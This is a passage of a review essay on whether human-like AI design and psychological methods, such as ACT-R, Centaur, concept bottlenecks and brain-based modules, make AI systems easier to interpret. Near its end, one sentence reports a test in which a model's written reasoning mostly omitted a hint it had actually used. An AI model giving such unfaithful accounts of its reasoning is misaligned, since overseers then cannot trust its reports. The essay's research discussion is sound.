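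Van Rooij and colleagues' main argument is a proof about an imaginary engineer, who can use any learning method and collect as many error-free examples as they like of situations and what people do in them. The engineer has to find a program of limited size, but it only needs to behave like people slightly more often than chance, and the search doesn't have to succeed every time. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that even this is intractable, so the time needed becomes astronomical as situations get more complex. They show that a fast method could also tell whether some small program fits a set of data perfectly or no small program does better than chance, which is a problem already known to be intractable.

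Guerzhoy objects that the proof requires the learning method to work on any data that a computer can generate efficiently, which could include the output of a code designed to be unbreakable. Human behaviour is far more regular. Chess players, for example, nearly always follow the rules. He points out that the same proof would show that no system can learn the easy task of sorting pictures by whether their average brightness is above the midpoint of the scale. In his view, the proof shows only that no method can learn everything, which computer scientists already knew.

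A defender of the proof could reply that people with pen and paper can follow any algorithm, so their behaviour might include patterns that are impossible to learn. Guerzhoy answers that the data would also include the steps people write down, which could make learning easier, and that nobody has shown that people do follow arbitrary algorithms. His objection seems to defeat the proof as it stands, because a result about the hardest possible data need not apply to data about people. He does not claim to have proved that human-like AI is feasible.

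Van Rooij and colleagues also point out, as a further argument against makeism, that different algorithms can produce the same behaviour, so a machine that behaved exactly like a person would still leave open how people think. But a system that is nothing like a mind can still show what is possible. GPT-3, for example, showed that the spiral of musical pitch can be learned from text. Van Rooij and colleagues accept simulations as demonstrations of this kind. Their warning also concerns conclusions about people, so it does not count against using psychologists' methods to understand the machine.

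### Post-training and the fit to human behaviour

Researchers can measure how closely a system's behaviour resembles people's. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) did so in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, using Psych-201, a dataset they collected of 25,906,599 responses from 208,021 participants in hundreds of experiments. It is 3.5 times as large as its predecessor, Psych-101, and includes more studies of children and of people from different cultures.

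Each record is a written transcript of one person's session, with the instructions, the items and every response. In one experiment, people pressed one key if a compound such as "seaplane" was a real word and another if it was not. A language model reads the transcript up to each response and assigns a probability, *p*, to what the person did next. Its score is the average −log *p* across responses, so lower is better. Pretraining reduces the same kind of penalty. The researchers scored the models on participants they had set aside for testing. The best model, Qwen2.5-72B, scored 1.557, equivalent to giving every actual response a probability of about 21%.

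Binz and colleagues compared base models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families with their post-trained versions. They report the difference as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Post-training made predictions worse in almost every comparison. The average *d* was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models that also process images. These effects are small. If the scores followed bell curves, a *d* of 0.14 would mean that a random score from the reasoning model was worse than one from its base model about 54% of the time.

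However, the gap has grown. For instruction-tuned models in the Qwen family, it was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Over the same period, the base models became better at predicting people. The growing gap may help explain why CogBench, which tested older models, found that post-training on human ratings brought models closer to people. CogBench also compared overall profiles of behaviour rather than individual responses.

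Post-training may make models too certain, but that can't be the whole explanation for their higher penalties, because Binz and colleagues found that post-training also made models less accurate at predicting what people do. Excess certainty alone can raise the penalty without reducing accuracy. Suppose people choose option A 70% of the time. A model that gives A a probability of 70% has an average penalty of 0.61, while one that gives it 99% has a penalty of 1.39. Both give A the highest probability, so they would be equally accurate.

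The gap between base and post-trained models was largest in experiments on language and reasoning. The researchers suggest that base models capture human language and habits of thought because they learn to predict what people write, while post-training rewards helpful and correct answers. Post-training does not always make models worse at predicting people, though. Centaur, which was post-trained on people's choices, predicted them better than its base model did, even in new experiments.

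Many researchers try to make a model more human-like by describing a particular person in the prompt. Binz and colleagues added each participant's age, gender, nationality, education and questionnaire results to the prompt where available. This hardly changed how well the models predicted that participant's responses, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02. Such prompts might still make a model's answers resemble those of a group.

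Psych-201 has its own construct validity problem. It measures how well a model predicts a person's next response from a transcript that includes their earlier ones. This is close to what base models are trained to do, and it differs from asking a model to take part in the experiment. A model could predict people well and still make different choices when acting as an assistant. The comparisons also cover only open models, so the size of the gap in the leading closed models is unknown.

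### Which methods depend on a human-like system

Binz and colleagues' results weaken methods that assume an AI system behaves like a person, such as using human norms to interpret a personality score or expecting a model to make the same errors people make. The results also partly weaken the use of fitted cognitive models. For example, psychologists established what the weight on kindness means in the equations for polite speech by studying people, and that meaning may not carry over to a post-trained model. These methods are weakest for post-trained models, where they would be most useful because those are the models most people use.

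The results do not affect methods that assume only that a system was shaped by its training objective. McCoy and colleagues derived GPT-4's errors on ciphers from the task of predicting text, without assuming that GPT-4 resembled a person. The same approach can even explain the pattern in Psych-201, since a system trained on what people write should predict people well, and rewarding it for correct answers should make it less likely to repeat their mistakes. Experiments that swap activations do not require a human-like system either, because they can show that a hypothesis borrowed from psychology is wrong.

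## The argument for building AI with human-like structure

Researchers could build AI out of human-like processes instead of looking for methods that work on any system. What psychologists know about people would then apply to the AI from the start.

### Four premises

Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. People already have concepts and theories that correctly describe many human thought processes.
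2. Engineers can build a useful AI system out of those processes.
3. The concepts and theories that describe the processes in people also describe them in the system.
4. People need less reverse-engineering to understand a system they can describe in this way.

If all four are true, such a system would be easier to interpret than an ordinary neural network. Any user already has some of the concepts, such as belief, goal and forgetting, but only specialists know the theories' equations for memory and choice. The argument therefore offers more to an engineer than to a user.

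Every premise is at least partly empirical. Evidence could show that psychologists have misunderstood human thought, or that engineers can't build anything useful from what psychologists know. Whether a theory of a human process also fits a system modeled on that process is an empirical question too. It would fit an exact copy by definition, but real systems only approximate human processes, and most contain learned parts that nobody copied from anything. The claim about reverse-engineering is a comparison, which researchers could test by timing how long people take to find a fault in each kind of system.

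### How a cognitive architecture exposes its workings

A cognitive architecture is a general program for thinking, to which a researcher adds the knowledge needed for a particular task. One of the best known is ACT-R, developed by John Anderson, the psychologist who also developed rational analysis. It has separate modules for goals, memory, vision and hand movements. Each has a buffer, a store that holds one item at a time. The rest of the program consists of if–then rules. About every 50 milliseconds of simulated time, ACT-R picks one rule whose conditions match the contents of the buffers and carries it out.

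A simplified ACT-R program for adding 36 and 59 might leave this record:

| Current goal | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Add the units, 6 and 9 | If the goal is to add two digits, look up their sum | Memory returns 15 |
| Write down 15 | If the sum is 10 or more, write its last digit and carry 1 | 5, with a carry |
| Add the tens, 3 and 5 | If the goal is to add two digits, look up their sum | Memory returns 8 |
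| Write down 8 | If there is a carry, add 1 before writing | 9, so the answer is 95 |

If the program answered 85, a researcher could see from the record that it had failed to carry. If it answered 94, the researcher could see that memory had returned 14 for 6 + 9. To learn the same thing about a neural network, the researcher would have to guess that the network represents a carry, find the activations that represent it and swap them.

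ACT-R's memory is also open to inspection. In its simplest form, each fact has an activation of

*A* = ln(*t*₁^−0.5 + *t*₂^−0.5 + …)

where each *t* is the number of seconds since the program used the fact. Recalling the fact takes *F* × e^(−*A*) seconds, where *F* is a constant. Suppose the program used 6 + 9 = 15 both 4 and 100 seconds ago, and 7 + 8 = 15 only once, 100 seconds ago. The sums in the brackets are 0.6 and 0.1. If *F* is 0.2, recalling 6 + 9 takes about a third of a second and recalling 7 + 8 takes two seconds. Anyone who asks why the program was slow can find the reason in its history.

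This clarity has drawbacks. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) point out that most cognitive architectures explain only a few psychological findings on narrow tasks, and that experts spent years building them by hand.

### Causal models and programs that people can edit

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) made an influential case for human-like design. They distinguished pattern recognition, which means learning which features predict the right answer, from model building, which means learning what causes what. A model builder can use this causal knowledge to explain events, plan, and imagine what might have happened instead. They think human thought is mainly model building, with pattern recognition to speed it up.

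Lake and colleagues wanted machines to have some of the abilities that children have early in life. Infants expect objects to be solid and to keep existing. A child who watches an expert play a new video game assumes the player wants something, and can work out from this which objects are good and which are bad. The researchers also wanted machines to build new ideas from parts they already have, and to use what they learned on one task to learn the next faster.

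Lake and colleagues were mainly concerned with learning quickly from little data. But a causal model could also be easier to interpret if its parts corresponded to things people have words for, such as an object's weight or a player's goal. This would depend on how the machine got the model. Lake and colleagues allow that future networks might learn such abilities without engineers building them in. If a network learned about weight by itself, the activations representing weight would be unlabeled, so researchers would still have to find them.

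Joshua Tenenbaum, who also worked on that paper, has since proposed a way to keep the parts readable. *Language Is Not All You Need* (Tenenbaum, 2026) describes systems in which a language model translates ordinary language into a probabilistic program. Such a program contains random choices, so it describes a range of possible situations, and other software can use it to infer the probable causes of an observation.

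Suppose a user says that Val and Gale lost a canoe race to Sam and Kay, and asks how hard Sam tried. The language model turns the result and the question into code. It then suggests in plain words what might matter, such as stronger athletes tending to try harder, and writes a small program with variables for strength and effort. If the user adds that one athlete has a stomach virus, the system extends the program to account for the illness.

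A user who doubts the answer can find the assumption about stronger athletes, delete it and run the program again. A language model that answers directly gives the user no comparable way to check its answer. However, the program shows how the answer follows from the assumptions, but not why the language model chose them or what it left out. Tenenbaum also concedes that these systems are small prototypes, and that scientists wrote at least part of the code in the areas where such programs predict human judgements best.

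In *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People*, Collins and colleagues (2024) apply similar ideas to "thought partners", systems that help people think. They require that the system understand the user, that the user understand the system, and that both understand the world well enough for the task. They recommend explicit models of the user and the world, written as programs that people can inspect and edit.

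One example, WatChat, explains surprising behaviour in computer code. In JavaScript, "5" + 3 gives "53", while "5" − 3 gives 2. A programmer who finds this odd probably has a mistaken idea of how JavaScript treats text and numbers. WatChat tries to infer the mistake and explain the result in a way that addresses it. Another, CLIPS, infers what someone is planning from their words and actions, so that it can help.

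Collins and colleagues distinguish human-centred systems from human-like ones. A good partner has to behave in ways people can follow, but it should also make up for their limitations, so it shouldn't copy them in everything. This claim is weaker than the argument's premises, because a system could model its user in human terms and still do its own calculations differently.

### Cognitive emulation and what became of it

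Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded the London company Conjecture in 2022 to work on AI safety. Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) proposed building AI that emulates human thinking, so that a system that played chess well, for example, would do so for the same reasons as a good human player. The company wanted to copy the steps of human reasoning rather than simulate neurons, and any kind of code or network could carry out each step.

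Conjecture used the word "Magic" for any computation that works although nobody knows how. It accepted that a useful system would need some Magic, but wanted to use as little as possible and to know where it was. It wanted Magic in AI systems to be marked, much as programmers using the language Rust must label code "unsafe" if it lacks the usual protections against memory errors.

It also aimed to keep a system's abilities within the human range, because laws and institutions rely on people having roughly human abilities and society has long experience of how people fail. Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) added that developers should divide a job into explicit reasoning steps and give each step to a small, specialised component. Users could then read and edit the steps.

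By the end of 2024, Conjecture was emphasizing software engineering more. In *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, Leahy and Alfour (2024) wanted developers to treat AI as software, with parts they can understand and test one at a time. The link to humans was mainly in the tasks, which they described as anything one could write on a sheet of paper for an intern. That December, Conjecture published tutorials on making simple games with its tool Tactics. In March 2026, Leahy announced that the company was winding down, and he joined ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of superintelligence.

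This is only weak evidence against cognitive emulation, since companies close for many reasons. Outsiders also never had much to test, because the original proposal withheld most of the technical details. Conjecture left them out because it thought other companies were racing to build the most powerful AI they could.

### The brain-based safety case

Mineault and colleagues note that people are the only known example of general intelligence. People usually cope with unfamiliar situations, explore safely and cooperate with one another. If these abilities come from the structure of the brain, engineers who understood that structure might be able to build safer AI.

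They review eight proposals, which range from simulating a brain in biological detail to training AI on brain recordings. But they list only two as ways to check that a system works as intended. One is to reverse-engineer AI using neuroscientists' methods. The other is to build better cognitive architectures, because engineers can inspect each module separately and monitor what passes between modules. Most of the brain-based case is therefore about safe behaviour rather than interpretation.

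A system can have human-like structure and still be hard to understand. The clearest example is a simulated brain, which would be as human-like in structure as possible but about as hard to understand as a real brain. Conjecture similarly argued that one might trust a copy of a trustworthy person's mind, but that the copy would still be a black box. Mineault and colleagues suggest that interpretability methods might one day help people understand and steer brain simulations, though they call this speculative.

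One proposal for getting beyond small, hand-built architectures is to collect a huge amount of data on human behaviour and train three models on it. The first would predict what people do, the second would write programs that explain this behaviour, and the third would quickly approximate the reasoning that the programs call for. If all three were neural networks, people could read the programs but not the networks that wrote or ran them.

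### How well people understand their own thinking

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed evidence that people often misreport the causes of their own behaviour. In one study, shoppers judged four pairs of stockings without knowing that all four were identical. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everybody denied its influence when asked. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices by naming a plausible cause, much as an outsider would. Giving a machine a human-like structure therefore would not necessarily make it transparent.

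Supporters of human-like design can reply that they rely on tested theories, not introspection. Psychologists discovered the effect of position on shoppers' choices by experiment, without having to believe the shoppers' own explanations. Similarly, someone looking for a fault in an ACT-R program reads its rules and buffers instead of asking it for an explanation.

This is a good reply, but it restricts the argument to processes that psychologists understand. They have a reasonable account of how a child adds two columns of digits, but much human intuition counts as Magic by Conjecture's own definition. In The Transmitter's *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, one of Mineault's team concedes that researchers know little about many of the abilities that matter most for safety. For example, a little carefully chosen noise can make a network label a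 chihuahua as a microwave, and nobody knows why people are so much harder to fool. Engineers can train a network to imitate an ability like this, but they have no theory from which to build it.

The shoppers in the stockings study gave explanations that left out what determined their choices. An AI system that puts its reasoning into words may do the same if a single network writes both the explanation and the answer. If one component instead passes only its written conclusion to the next, the text must contain whatever the next component uses.

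### Whether built-in structure can keep up

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that researchers repeatedly try to build human knowledge into AI, only for general methods that use more computation to outperform their systems. His examples included chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. If he is right, engineers may be able to build readable systems out of human-like processes, but few people will want to use them.

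Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, illustrates the pattern both as a winner and as a loser. Sutton counted it as a victory for massive search over programs based on human understanding of chess. Conjecture cited it as a system that took a lot of specialised human work and was far weaker than AlphaZero, which used less human knowledge and learned chess by playing against itself.

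Language processing has a similar history. In *What cognitive science can learn from AI*, Andrew Lampinen notes that researchers used to engineer a separate solution for each narrow problem, such as working out which noun a pronoun refers to. They now get better results by training one general model on a lot of varied data and then adapting it.

Conjecture expected its approach to be slower and its systems to be less powerful than a superintelligence, and considered this a safety advantage. That position is consistent, and a less capable system may well be worth having where mistakes could do serious harm. But the approach makes AI as a whole easier to interpret only if people choose its systems over more capable ones.

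Tenenbaum and Mineault's team have a more ambitious reply, which is to let machines learn the structure or write it themselves. A language model can write a new program for each problem, so the result no longer depends on how much experts can write by hand. This answers Sutton but makes the structure somewhat harder to read. A program could use a variable called "effort" in a way that has little to do with effort, and Tenenbaum notes that such names get their formal meaning only from the program around them. A reader therefore has to check what each variable does. This takes a little reverse-engineering, but it is much easier than finding the same variable in a network's activations.

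### Methods or designs

Lampinen raises a different doubt in *How cognitive science can contribute to AI*. He says the parts of his cognitive science training that have helped him most in AI research include designing experiments, ruling out alternative explanations, making sense of complicated behaviour and rational analysis. Very few involve copying a particular feature of the mind. He presents this as a personal view, but some neuroscientists say similar things about the brain. Anthony Zador, who worked on *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, told Middlebrooks (2024) that transformers are almost a counter-example to the successes of brain-inspired AI, because they are so unlike anything he expects to find in a brain. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), Thomas Naselaris describes AI research as "discovering new routes to intelligence" rather than re-creating human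 biology.

Defenders of brain-inspired design can point to older successes, such as artificial neurons, convolutional networks and reinforcement learning. These made AI more capable, but not easier to interpret. One borrowed idea, spreading each piece of knowledge over many units, made it harder to interpret. Copying the brain can therefore reduce interpretability, even though copying the steps of conscious reasoning can improve it.

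A better reply is that developers never chose designs for being easy to understand. They adopted transformers for their performance, so the success of transformers is no evidence about which designs are easiest to understand. Lampinen's experience is a good reason to expect more from cognitive scientists' methods in the near future, but it barely tests the premises of the design argument.

Lampinen's warning about toy problems is more damaging. A researcher who believes that the mind works by logic may design a logic puzzle, build a logical system that solves it and count its success as support for the theory. Lampinen calls this "setting your own homework". The best way to solve many tasks together may be quite different from the best way to solve each one alone. One commenter on his essay objected that even a narrow experiment on people tests a mind formed by a lifetime of varied experience.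 This is a fair defence of the experiments as evidence about people, but it doesn't guarantee that engineers can build a general system from the theories, each of which may describe only how people behave in one laboratory task.

### Human faults

People also start wars, favour their own group and fall for manipulation. Mineault and colleagues accept that a faithful copy of the brain would reproduce these faults, and that copying an exemplary person would not solve the problem, since even identical twins can lead very different lives. They recommend copying only the useful properties, such as robust perception and the ability to cooperate.

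Conjecture replied that familiar faults are easier to manage because society knows roughly when people can be trusted. It did not claim that people are inherently safe or that human thinking would hold up under extreme conditions. Familiar faults also help with interpretation, because someone looking for errors would know where to start. But most of society's experience with these faults comes from individual people working at human speed, and it may not apply to thousands of copies of the same system working much faster.

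Copying only some features of human cognition also weakens the argument's claim that theories about people would fit the machine. An engineer who used ACT-R in a product would probably remove forgetting, since a computer has little need for it, and the equation for recall times would then no longer apply. Conjecture expected that developers could leave out most emotions, values and desires without losing the ability to reason, but nobody knows whether human thought can be separated in this way.

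### Human-like parts or simple parts

Removing forgetting from ACT-R would make it less human-like but, if anything, easier to understand. An ACT-R program for addition would be just as readable if psychologists discovered that children add in some other way. This suggests that ACT-R is readable because it has a small number of separate, labelled parts.

Other systems point the same way:

| | Separate parts with known roles | Many entangled parts |
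|---|---|---|
| Human-like structure | An ACT-R program | A simulated brain |
| Structure unlike a person's | A microprocessor | A large language model |

Engineers understand a microprocessor completely, although nothing in it resembles a person. People can also write a system by hand and still not understand it. Leahy and Alfour retell a former employee's account of Oracle's database, which has millions of lines of code that nobody fully understands. After changing a single line, programmers have to run millions of tests, which takes days. Leahy and Alfour propose making systems simpler, which doesn't require the parts to be human-like.

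A system with human-like intelligence may be hard to keep simple. An essay in Communications of the ACM recommends storing knowledge as explicit facts. A program that stores "Kennedy visited Berlin" and "Berlin is part of Germany" can easily infer that Kennedy visited Germany, and a person can check each step. But the essay also predicts that truly intelligent systems will be full of complexity, as brains are. A million facts that are each easy to read could still be hard to understand together.

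Human-like structure might still help in two ways. First, people would recognize some of the system's parts. They would immediately understand a part that stores goals, but they would have to study an unfamiliar part to learn what it does, even if it were separate and simple. Second, a system that solved problems as people do should surprise its users less often, even if they never looked inside it, because its performance would better match their expectations about which tasks are hard. Tenenbaum reports that in December 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got a perfect score on the AIME, a difficult contest for American high-school students, but less than 75% on a contest for third and fourth graders.

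To measure these benefits, researchers would need to compare systems that are equally simple and modular but differ in how closely their parts match human thought. They could then test whether people predict the more human-like system's answers more accurately or find its faults faster. Comparing a small cognitive architecture with a large language model would not be enough, because the two also differ in size, complexity and ability.

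## Evidence from systems built to be more human-like

Nobody appears to have run that comparison in full. Researchers have built systems with human-like parts, representations or behaviour, but have mostly measured their accuracy or their resemblance to humans, and rarely how well people understand them.

### What a fair test would measure

The two systems should be equally simple and modular, have the same training data and be about the same size. Researchers could measure how well people understand each system by asking participants to predict its answers, find the part responsible for a planted error and repair it without breaking anything else.

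If a system answers 80% of questions correctly, someone who always expects the right answer will predict its answers correctly 80% of the time without understanding the system. Participants would have to beat that baseline, and the most informative questions would be those the system gets wrong.

Evaluations should also score people's ability to predict a model's outputs separately from their ability to correct its mistakes. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed 3,800 people models that gave identical outputs but differed in how many features they used and whether their workings were visible. People predicted the outputs more accurately when the model had few features and its workings were visible. But seeing a model's workings made them worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

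The test should also record how accurate each system is, because a developer will want to know how much performance the extra understanding costs.

### Networks that have to name what they see

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that must pass its information through a list of concepts chosen by people. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the name in 2020. In their bird classifier, the first stage scores a photograph on 112 features, such as wing colour. The second stage uses only those scores to classify the bird as one of 200 species. If the classification is wrong, a user can look for an incorrect score, correct it and rerun the second stage.

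The loss in accuracy depended on the task and the training. An ordinary network misidentified 17.5% of the birds. The bottleneck model misidentified 19.9% when the researchers trained both stages together, and 24.3% when they trained the first stage before the second. On knee X-rays, where the concepts were clinical signs such as bone spurs, the bottleneck model was as accurate as an ordinary network. Correcting two concepts cut the bottleneck model's typical grading error from over 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. But the corrections came from labels already in the dataset, so the experiment did not test whether a doctor would notice which concepts were wrong.

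The concepts may also carry information that their names don't suggest, a problem known as leakage. Suppose the first stage scores "yellow beak" at 0.91 for one species and 0.97 for another. A user reads both as "yes", but the second stage can use the difference to tell the species apart. In 2021 Anita Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated leakage with a network that classified handwritten digits as odd or even. Its only concepts were "this is a 4" and "this is a 5". It still did better than chance on digits other than 4 and 5, so the two scores must have contained other information about the digit.

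Developers can prevent this leakage by rounding every concept to yes or no. But if the list of concepts is incomplete, the network may then lack information it needs, and its accuracy will fall. Leakage therefore makes bottleneck models compare too favorably with ordinary networks, since part of their accuracy may come from information that users cannot read.

Concept bottleneck models are good evidence that named parts can help people correct a system. They are weaker evidence for human-like structure, because people supply only the list of concepts, and an ordinary network still performs every step from pixels to a concept such as "yellow beak".

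### Modules based on brain networks

*Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (AlKhamissi, De Sabbata et al., 2025) describes a language model with four modules based on networks in the human brain. Neuroscientists have found separate networks that respond mainly to language, to demanding problems, to other people's thoughts, and to memory and imagination. The researchers called the corresponding modules language, logic, social and world.

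The researchers started with an ordinary pretrained model and made four copies of every layer. They added a small network, the router, that sends each token to one of the copies. To give these copies, or modules, different roles, they collected 3,055 worked answers to problems in mathematics, social reasoning and general knowledge. GPT-4o labelled each sentence with the module that should handle it, and the researchers trained each module on its own sentences. They then trained the router to choose among the modules. Finally, they trained the whole system on 939,000 ordinary examples without labels, and the modules largely kept their roles.

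The router's choices make sense to people. On 1,000 six-word sentences, its probability of choosing the social module correlated at 0.7 with human ratings of how much each sentence concerned someone's mental state. The modules also affect behaviour as expected. Removing the logic module sharply lowered mathematics scores, while removing the social module slightly raised them.

AlKhamissi and colleagues also applied the tests that neuroscientists use to locate these networks in individual brains. The test for demanding problems identified the logic module. The language test identified the language module in early layers but the world module in later ones. The test for thinking about other minds often missed the social module, but it used only ten pairs of examples, so the failure may be due to noise.

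The study comes closer than most to a matched comparison because it had two controls trained on the same data. One was an ordinary network, and the other had four modules without assigned roles. The table shows the percentage of questions each version of Llama 3.2 3B answered correctly.

| Test | Ordinary network | Modules without assigned roles | Brain-based modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 58.0 | 51.6 | 57.2 |
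| Harder mathematics (Minerva) | 14.4 | 12.3 | 13.0 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 48.6 | 45.2 | 45.4 |
| Varied reasoning (BBH) | 44.1 | 42.2 | 42.0 |

Splitting the network into modules lowered its scores, and giving the modules roles recovered some of the loss, mainly in mathematics. AlKhamissi and colleagues describe the result as matching or exceeding comparable systems, which is a fair description of the comparison with the other modular network but slightly overstates the comparison with the ordinary one. A smaller version, based on Llama 3.2 1B, scored 31.2% on general knowledge, compared with 29.7% for the ordinary network, but 59.6% on easy science questions, compared with 64.3%. The system also needs more memory because it stores four copies of every layer, even though each token uses only one.

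On CogBench, the set of psychology experiments described earlier, the larger brain-based systems behaved more like people than their controls did. But nobody asked people to predict the systems' answers or find their faults. It is useful that a user can see that the logic module handled a token, but each module is an ordinary network, so a user who knows that the logic module produced a wrong sum still can't tell whether it failed to carry a digit.

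The controls also can't separate the benefit of copying the brain from the benefit of having labels. AlKhamissi and colleagues write that the same method would work for any meaningful division, such as by technical subject or natural language. A model with modules for law, medicine, cookery and sport might be just as easy to follow. To test the design argument, researchers would need to have people work with both a model like this and the brain-like one.

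The method may not scale easily either. The largest system had 3 billion parameters per copy of the base model, which is small by current standards. In a design that used fewer resources by sharing some components between modules, the modules specialised as intended in the 1-billion-parameter version but not in the 3-billion-parameter one.

### Matching human judgements of similarity

Some researchers change a network's representations without changing its architecture. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler et al., Nature, 2025) takes this approach. People organise what they see at several levels of abstraction. For example, two breeds of dog are alike, a dog and a fish are both animals, and both differ from a chair. The researchers found that vision models capture some of these levels poorly.

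One research team adjusted a vision model's representations to predict a large set of human judgements about which of three pictured objects was the odd one out. The team then used the adjusted model to make the same kind of judgement about many more pictures than people could have rated, and trained other vision models to agree with those judgements.

The retrained models matched people's similarity judgements more often on several datasets, including a new one designed to cover different levels. They also learned new categories better from a few examples and performed better on unusual pictures. In this case, making representations more human-like improved performance.

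The paper presents the method as a step towards more interpretable AI. Its experiments measured fit to human judgements, generalisation and robustness, but not whether people could predict the models' answers or understand their representations. Users may well be less surprised by a model that confuses one dog with another than by one that confuses a dog with a chair, but that remains to be tested.

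Training a network to match human similarity judgements should also do little to make its individual units easier to read, because rotating a network's representations changes what each unit responds to but not the distances between items. Suppose one unit represents "animal" and another "metal", so that a dog is at (1, 0) and a spoon is at (0, 1). Rotating these points by 45 degrees moves the dog to (0.71, 0.71) and the spoon to (−0.71, 0.71). The distance between them is still 1.41, but each unit now responds to both features. The original and rotated versions would match human similarity judgements equally well, so training on similarity alone does not favour the original, whose units are easier to label.

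### Centaur

AI systems can be trained specifically to behave like people. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B to predict what people do in psychology experiments, and called the result Centaur. The training data, Psych-101, contained written transcripts of 60,092 people making 10,681,650 choices in 160 experiments.

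The training penalty counted only errors in predicting people's choices, so Centaur did not have to learn to write instructions. The researchers left Llama's original weights unchanged and added new ones, equal in number to 0.15% of the original total. Training took about five days on a single graphics processor.

They then compared Centaur with Llama and with cognitive models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. The table gives each model's average penalty, −log *p*, for people's actual choices, and a lower penalty means better predictions.

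| Test data | Centaur | Llama | Specialised cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| The two-step task with magic carpets instead of spaceships | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A slot-machine task with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a subject missing from the training data | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

Centaur's penalty of 0.44 is equivalent to giving each actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the specialised models. Centaur beat them in all but one of the experiments where the researchers had a specialised model for comparison. This is impressive, especially as a single system made all the predictions.

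Binz and colleagues also let Centaur play by itself, feeding its own choices back into the transcript. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek's cognitive models had failed this harder test in the inspection game. On the horizon task, Centaur averaged 54.1 points, against 52.8 for people, and explored unfamiliar machines about as much as people do. On the two-step task, some of its simulated players planned, some acted from habit and some did both, as in the human data.

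### What Centaur explains

Critics mostly accept that Centaur predicts well, but doubt that it explains anything. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism for how people make choices. The paper adds that the same method could fit any data with statistical regularities, whether or not a mind produced them. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) makes a similar objection about the two-step task. Centaur reproduces the human mixture of planning and habit, but it has no explicit mechanism for working out where each spaceship is likely to lead.

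Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues agree in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that Psych-101 is a valuable resource, but dispute that Centaur contributes to a theory of cognition. Bowers told Science magazine that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits in a memory test, whereas people usually manage about seven. A psychologist who used Centaur to predict people's performance on this test would be badly wrong, while a theory that included a limited memory store would at least have predicted a limit.

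Centaur may also rely on shortcuts. Wei Liu and Nai Ding took transcripts of several experiments and either removed the instructions or replaced them with an instruction to answer "J" every time. A system that understood the new instruction should have predicted "J". Centaur often still predicted people's original choices, and did so better than the specialised cognitive models. It generally predicted best with the proper instructions, so they did have some effect. But a transcript also contains the person's earlier choices, and Centaur can use patterns in them without understanding the task. For example, someone who has pressed the same key five times may well press it again.

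Some results from Centaur's developers answer part of this criticism. In one experiment, players had to predict the moves of either people or an artificial agent. Centaur, like the human players, predicted people well (64% correct) and the agent badly (35%). So the trained system does not predict every kind of behaviour equally well. But *Not Even Wrong* was criticising the training method, which could presumably have produced a model of the agent instead.

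Binz and colleagues found that Centaur outperformed Llama on the new tasks in Psych-201, with an average Cohen's *d* of 0.28 (standard error 0.10). This makes it unlikely that Centaur had only memorised the original experiments. However, it could still be using general shortcuts, such as predicting that people will repeat their last choice, which would help in many new tasks too.

The developers mainly defend Centaur as a tool for building theories. In their 2025 paper, they say the next step is to turn it into a unified theory of cognition, and they give an example of how this might work. In one experiment, fewer than 100 participants chose between two products using ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. The researchers asked the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to describe how people chose. In its description, they picked the product with more positive ratings and used the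 most reliable expert to break ties.

The researchers turned this description into a cognitive model. It fitted the choices better than the three strategies in the original study, but much worse than Centaur. On the Akaike information criterion, where lower scores are better, as with the BIC, the new strategy scored 181.7 and Centaur 72.5. The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted and the new strategy did not. In these cases, people had preferred a product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. Replacing the strict tie-break with a weighted average of the two rules lowered the score to 71.7.

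This is a good use for an opaque system. Centaur showed which choices were predictable, so the researchers knew that their equation was missing something and where to look. They got a readable explanation by writing a second model rather than finding one inside Centaur. For future work, they suggest studying how Centaur represents information with sparse autoencoders, which others have already used on ordinary language models.

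Centaur and Llama have the same architecture and nearly the same weights, but Centaur behaves much more like people in these experiments. Nobody has shown that Centaur is easier to interpret, as it should be if human-like behaviour made a system interpretable. Its activations predict brain activity slightly better than Llama's, but even a large improvement would not show what its units represent. For people reading sentences, the correlation was higher by an average of 0.007, a difference that was statistically significant across all layers together but not in any single layer.

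Written reasoning can also look human-like but omit what led to the answer. In a 2025 test by Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where the model had used one.

### Readable circuits without imitating people

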